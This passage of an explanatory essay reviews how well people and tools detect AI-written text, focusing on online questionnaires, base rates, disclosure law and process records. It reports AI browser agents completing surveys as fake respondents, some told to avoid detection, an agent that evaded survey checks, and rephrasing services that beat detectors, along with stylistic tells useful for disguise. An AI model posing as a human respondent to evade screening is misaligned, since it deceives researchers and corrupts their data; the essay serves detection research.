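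Even a low error rate adds up when someone's work is checked many times. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, a student who submits 40 essays has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. If the errors instead depend on the student's style, fewer students get false flags, but those who do get them repeatedly. Each repeat flag may make a student look guiltier, although it adds almost no new evidence.

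### Spotting AI answers in online questionnaires

Researchers who pay people to answer questionnaires used to treat a sensible written answer as proof that a participant was a person paying attention. Language models can now write such answers in seconds, so these researchers have a reason to detect machine text.

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* was an early test of whether readers could screen out machine-written answers. Forty-two students, mostly of computer science, judged 20 short answers. Ten came from people in an earlier study who had explained whether they would buy a car at the price a salesperson or sales robot offered. ChatGPT wrote the other ten from the same information, and Undetectable.AI, a commercial service for evading AI detectors, rephrased them.

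The students mistook 20.7% of the human answers for AI and missed 26.9% of the machine ones. About half of them said they treated spelling and grammar mistakes as a sign of a human writer. That didn't help here, because the rephrased answers contained 13 mistakes and the human ones 10. The machine answers were written at a college reading level, while an 11-year-old could have followed the human ones. The researchers had left the rephrasing service on its "university" setting, and a simpler one might have made the machine answers harder to spot.

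Readers were less accurate on longer answers, almost entirely because they mistook long human answers for machine-written ones. When readers screen questionnaires, the respondents who put in the most effort are therefore the most likely to lose their pay. Detection software could not replace human readers in 2023, when none of the seven detectors in the study caught any of the rephrased answers.

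How useful this kind of screening is depends largely on where researchers recruit participants. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants copied, pasted and typed. They suspected AI use if a participant copied the survey's text and pasted in other text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific, compared with 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

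If readers made errors at the same rates as the students in the earlier study, only about 23% of the answers they flagged on Prolific would be machine-written, compared with about 95% on Mechanical Turk. Most of their accusations on Prolific would therefore fall on people who had written their own answers.

Two members of Xu and Malkin's team also judged the answers by reading them. They missed 11 of the 46 participants whom the records flagged and suspected 6 whom the records did not. (The paper's percentages imply slightly different counts.) They did better than the students, although the records are an imperfect standard. Xu and Malkin attribute the raters' success mainly to a lack of disguise. Most suspected AI users seem to have pasted in the chatbot's output.

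Some questions made the default style easy to see. When Xu and Malkin asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants did. Suspected AI users usually described the shape of a red ball as "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". A prompt that asked for ordinary answers could probably remove both signs.

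AI agents that fill in a whole survey through a web browser may make screening harder. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete their survey. Gemini's agent always refused. With a simple request, Claude's agent finished 5 of 10 attempts and Perplexity's finished all 10. When the prompt told them to act naturally and avoid detection, Claude's agent finished only 3 and Perplexity's only 2. Asking the agents to seem human made them more likely to refuse. This protection depends on developers choosing to make their agents refuse, so it wouldn't work against an agent that didn't.

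Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2025 paper by Sean Westwood, whose AI agent answered survey questions like a person and evaded detection. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings overstate the threat and mix up different risks. The journal they wrote to rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific, but neither fact shows they are wrong. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found a marked rise in AI-generated answers after 2022 across seven surveys.

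Many researchers may not notice answers written by language models in their own data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing such answers. Most of those 44 recognised them by their style. The other 56 may have designed their studies well enough to avoid them, never looked for them, or looked and missed them.

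This evidence does not show that readers are keeping pace with the models. The 2025 raters did well on undisguised text, and they knew what they were looking for. Outside experiments, readers get little feedback to correct outdated beliefs when a new model is released. Language models used as judges have improved much faster than human readers.

### Where human judgement works best

The best evidence for human judgement comes from people who regularly edit or write with language models. Russell and colleagues' five experienced readers reached a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 3% on their first articles. At those rates, about 62% of the flags in the 1,000-message example would be correct, compared with 14% for the reader who is right 75% of the time.

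A majority vote of the five did even better, with no false alarms on 150 human articles. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%, and at that rate 72% of the flags in the example would be correct. So even an almost perfect record on 300 articles doesn't justify punishing someone on the vote alone when machine text is rare. The articles were also long, and short messages would probably be harder to judge.

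Direct comparison helps too, and readers can sometimes do it themselves. A teacher can give a chatbot the same essay question and see whether a student's essay resembles the chatbot's answers. Xu and Malkin suggest a similar check for questionnaires, but note that it depends on guessing how participants prompt the model. Resemblance is also weaker evidence when the task leaves little room for variety.

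Knowing the writer may help more than any of this, mostly because an acquaintance can ask questions instead of relying on the style of the text. A friend can ask about a shared experience, and a teacher can ask a student to explain an argument in person. Recognising a familiar style is less reliable than it sounds. In Wellyanto and colleagues' small experiment, people could not reliably tell a friend's or colleague's writing from a model's.

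### What can support it

#### Detection software

Good detectors make far fewer errors than most readers. In the 1,000-message example, a tool that catches 97% of machine text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text would be correct in about nine of every ten flags. A reader's opinion adds information only if the reader and the tool make different mistakes. If both tend to flag formal or repetitive writing, their agreement is only weak evidence that a machine wrote the text.

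#### Disclosure

Disclosure duties could spare readers some of the guessing. In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a later regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of these duties unchanged. The one extension was for generative systems already on the market before 2 August, which had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm COBALT.

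People and organisations that use AI to write text on matters of public interest must also disclose that they did so. But Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, notes that AI-assisted content is exempt if a person reviews it before publication. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the European Commission's guidelines may make such exemptions narrower than they appear in the Act.

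The disclosure duty covers little of the writing discussed here, because advice to a friend, a dating profile or a student's essay is not normally a text on a matter of public interest. Marks in a model's output could cover more of it, but only if they survive editing and the reader has a way to check them. A missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since the text may come from an older system or from someone who ignores the rules.

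When disclosure is voluntary, people who use a chatbot have a strong reason not to mention it. Zhu and Molnar's participants judged senders more harshly if they were open about using a chatbot, but gave full credit to senders whose emails came with no information about chatbot use. Readers who rely on voluntary disclosure will therefore mostly learn about the honest users.

#### Proof of identity

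An identity check makes it harder for one operator to run thousands of accounts because it can show that an account belongs to a real person, but it can't show whether that person wrote the text. All of Xu and Malkin's participants on Mechanical Turk had approval rates above 98% for their earlier work, yet most apparently used AI. People can also transfer verified accounts to others. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker identification numbers.

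#### Records of the writing process

Records of how someone produced a text give more direct evidence of who wrote it than the finished text does. Xu and Malkin saw a participant paste in an answer containing the words "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, and then delete those words, so a reader of the finished answer could not have known they had been there.

Such records can be misleading. Someone who drafts answers in another program and pastes them in can look like an AI user, while someone who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves no record of pasting. Claude's browser agent entered text without producing normal typing or pasting events, although their absence was itself a clue. Even with copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

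Recording every keystroke also intrudes on people's privacy, and recording the screen intrudes more. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to tell participants what they collect, and they treat screen recording as a last resort. A writer who keeps their own drafts gives up less privacy and can show those drafts if a reader accuses them of using a machine.
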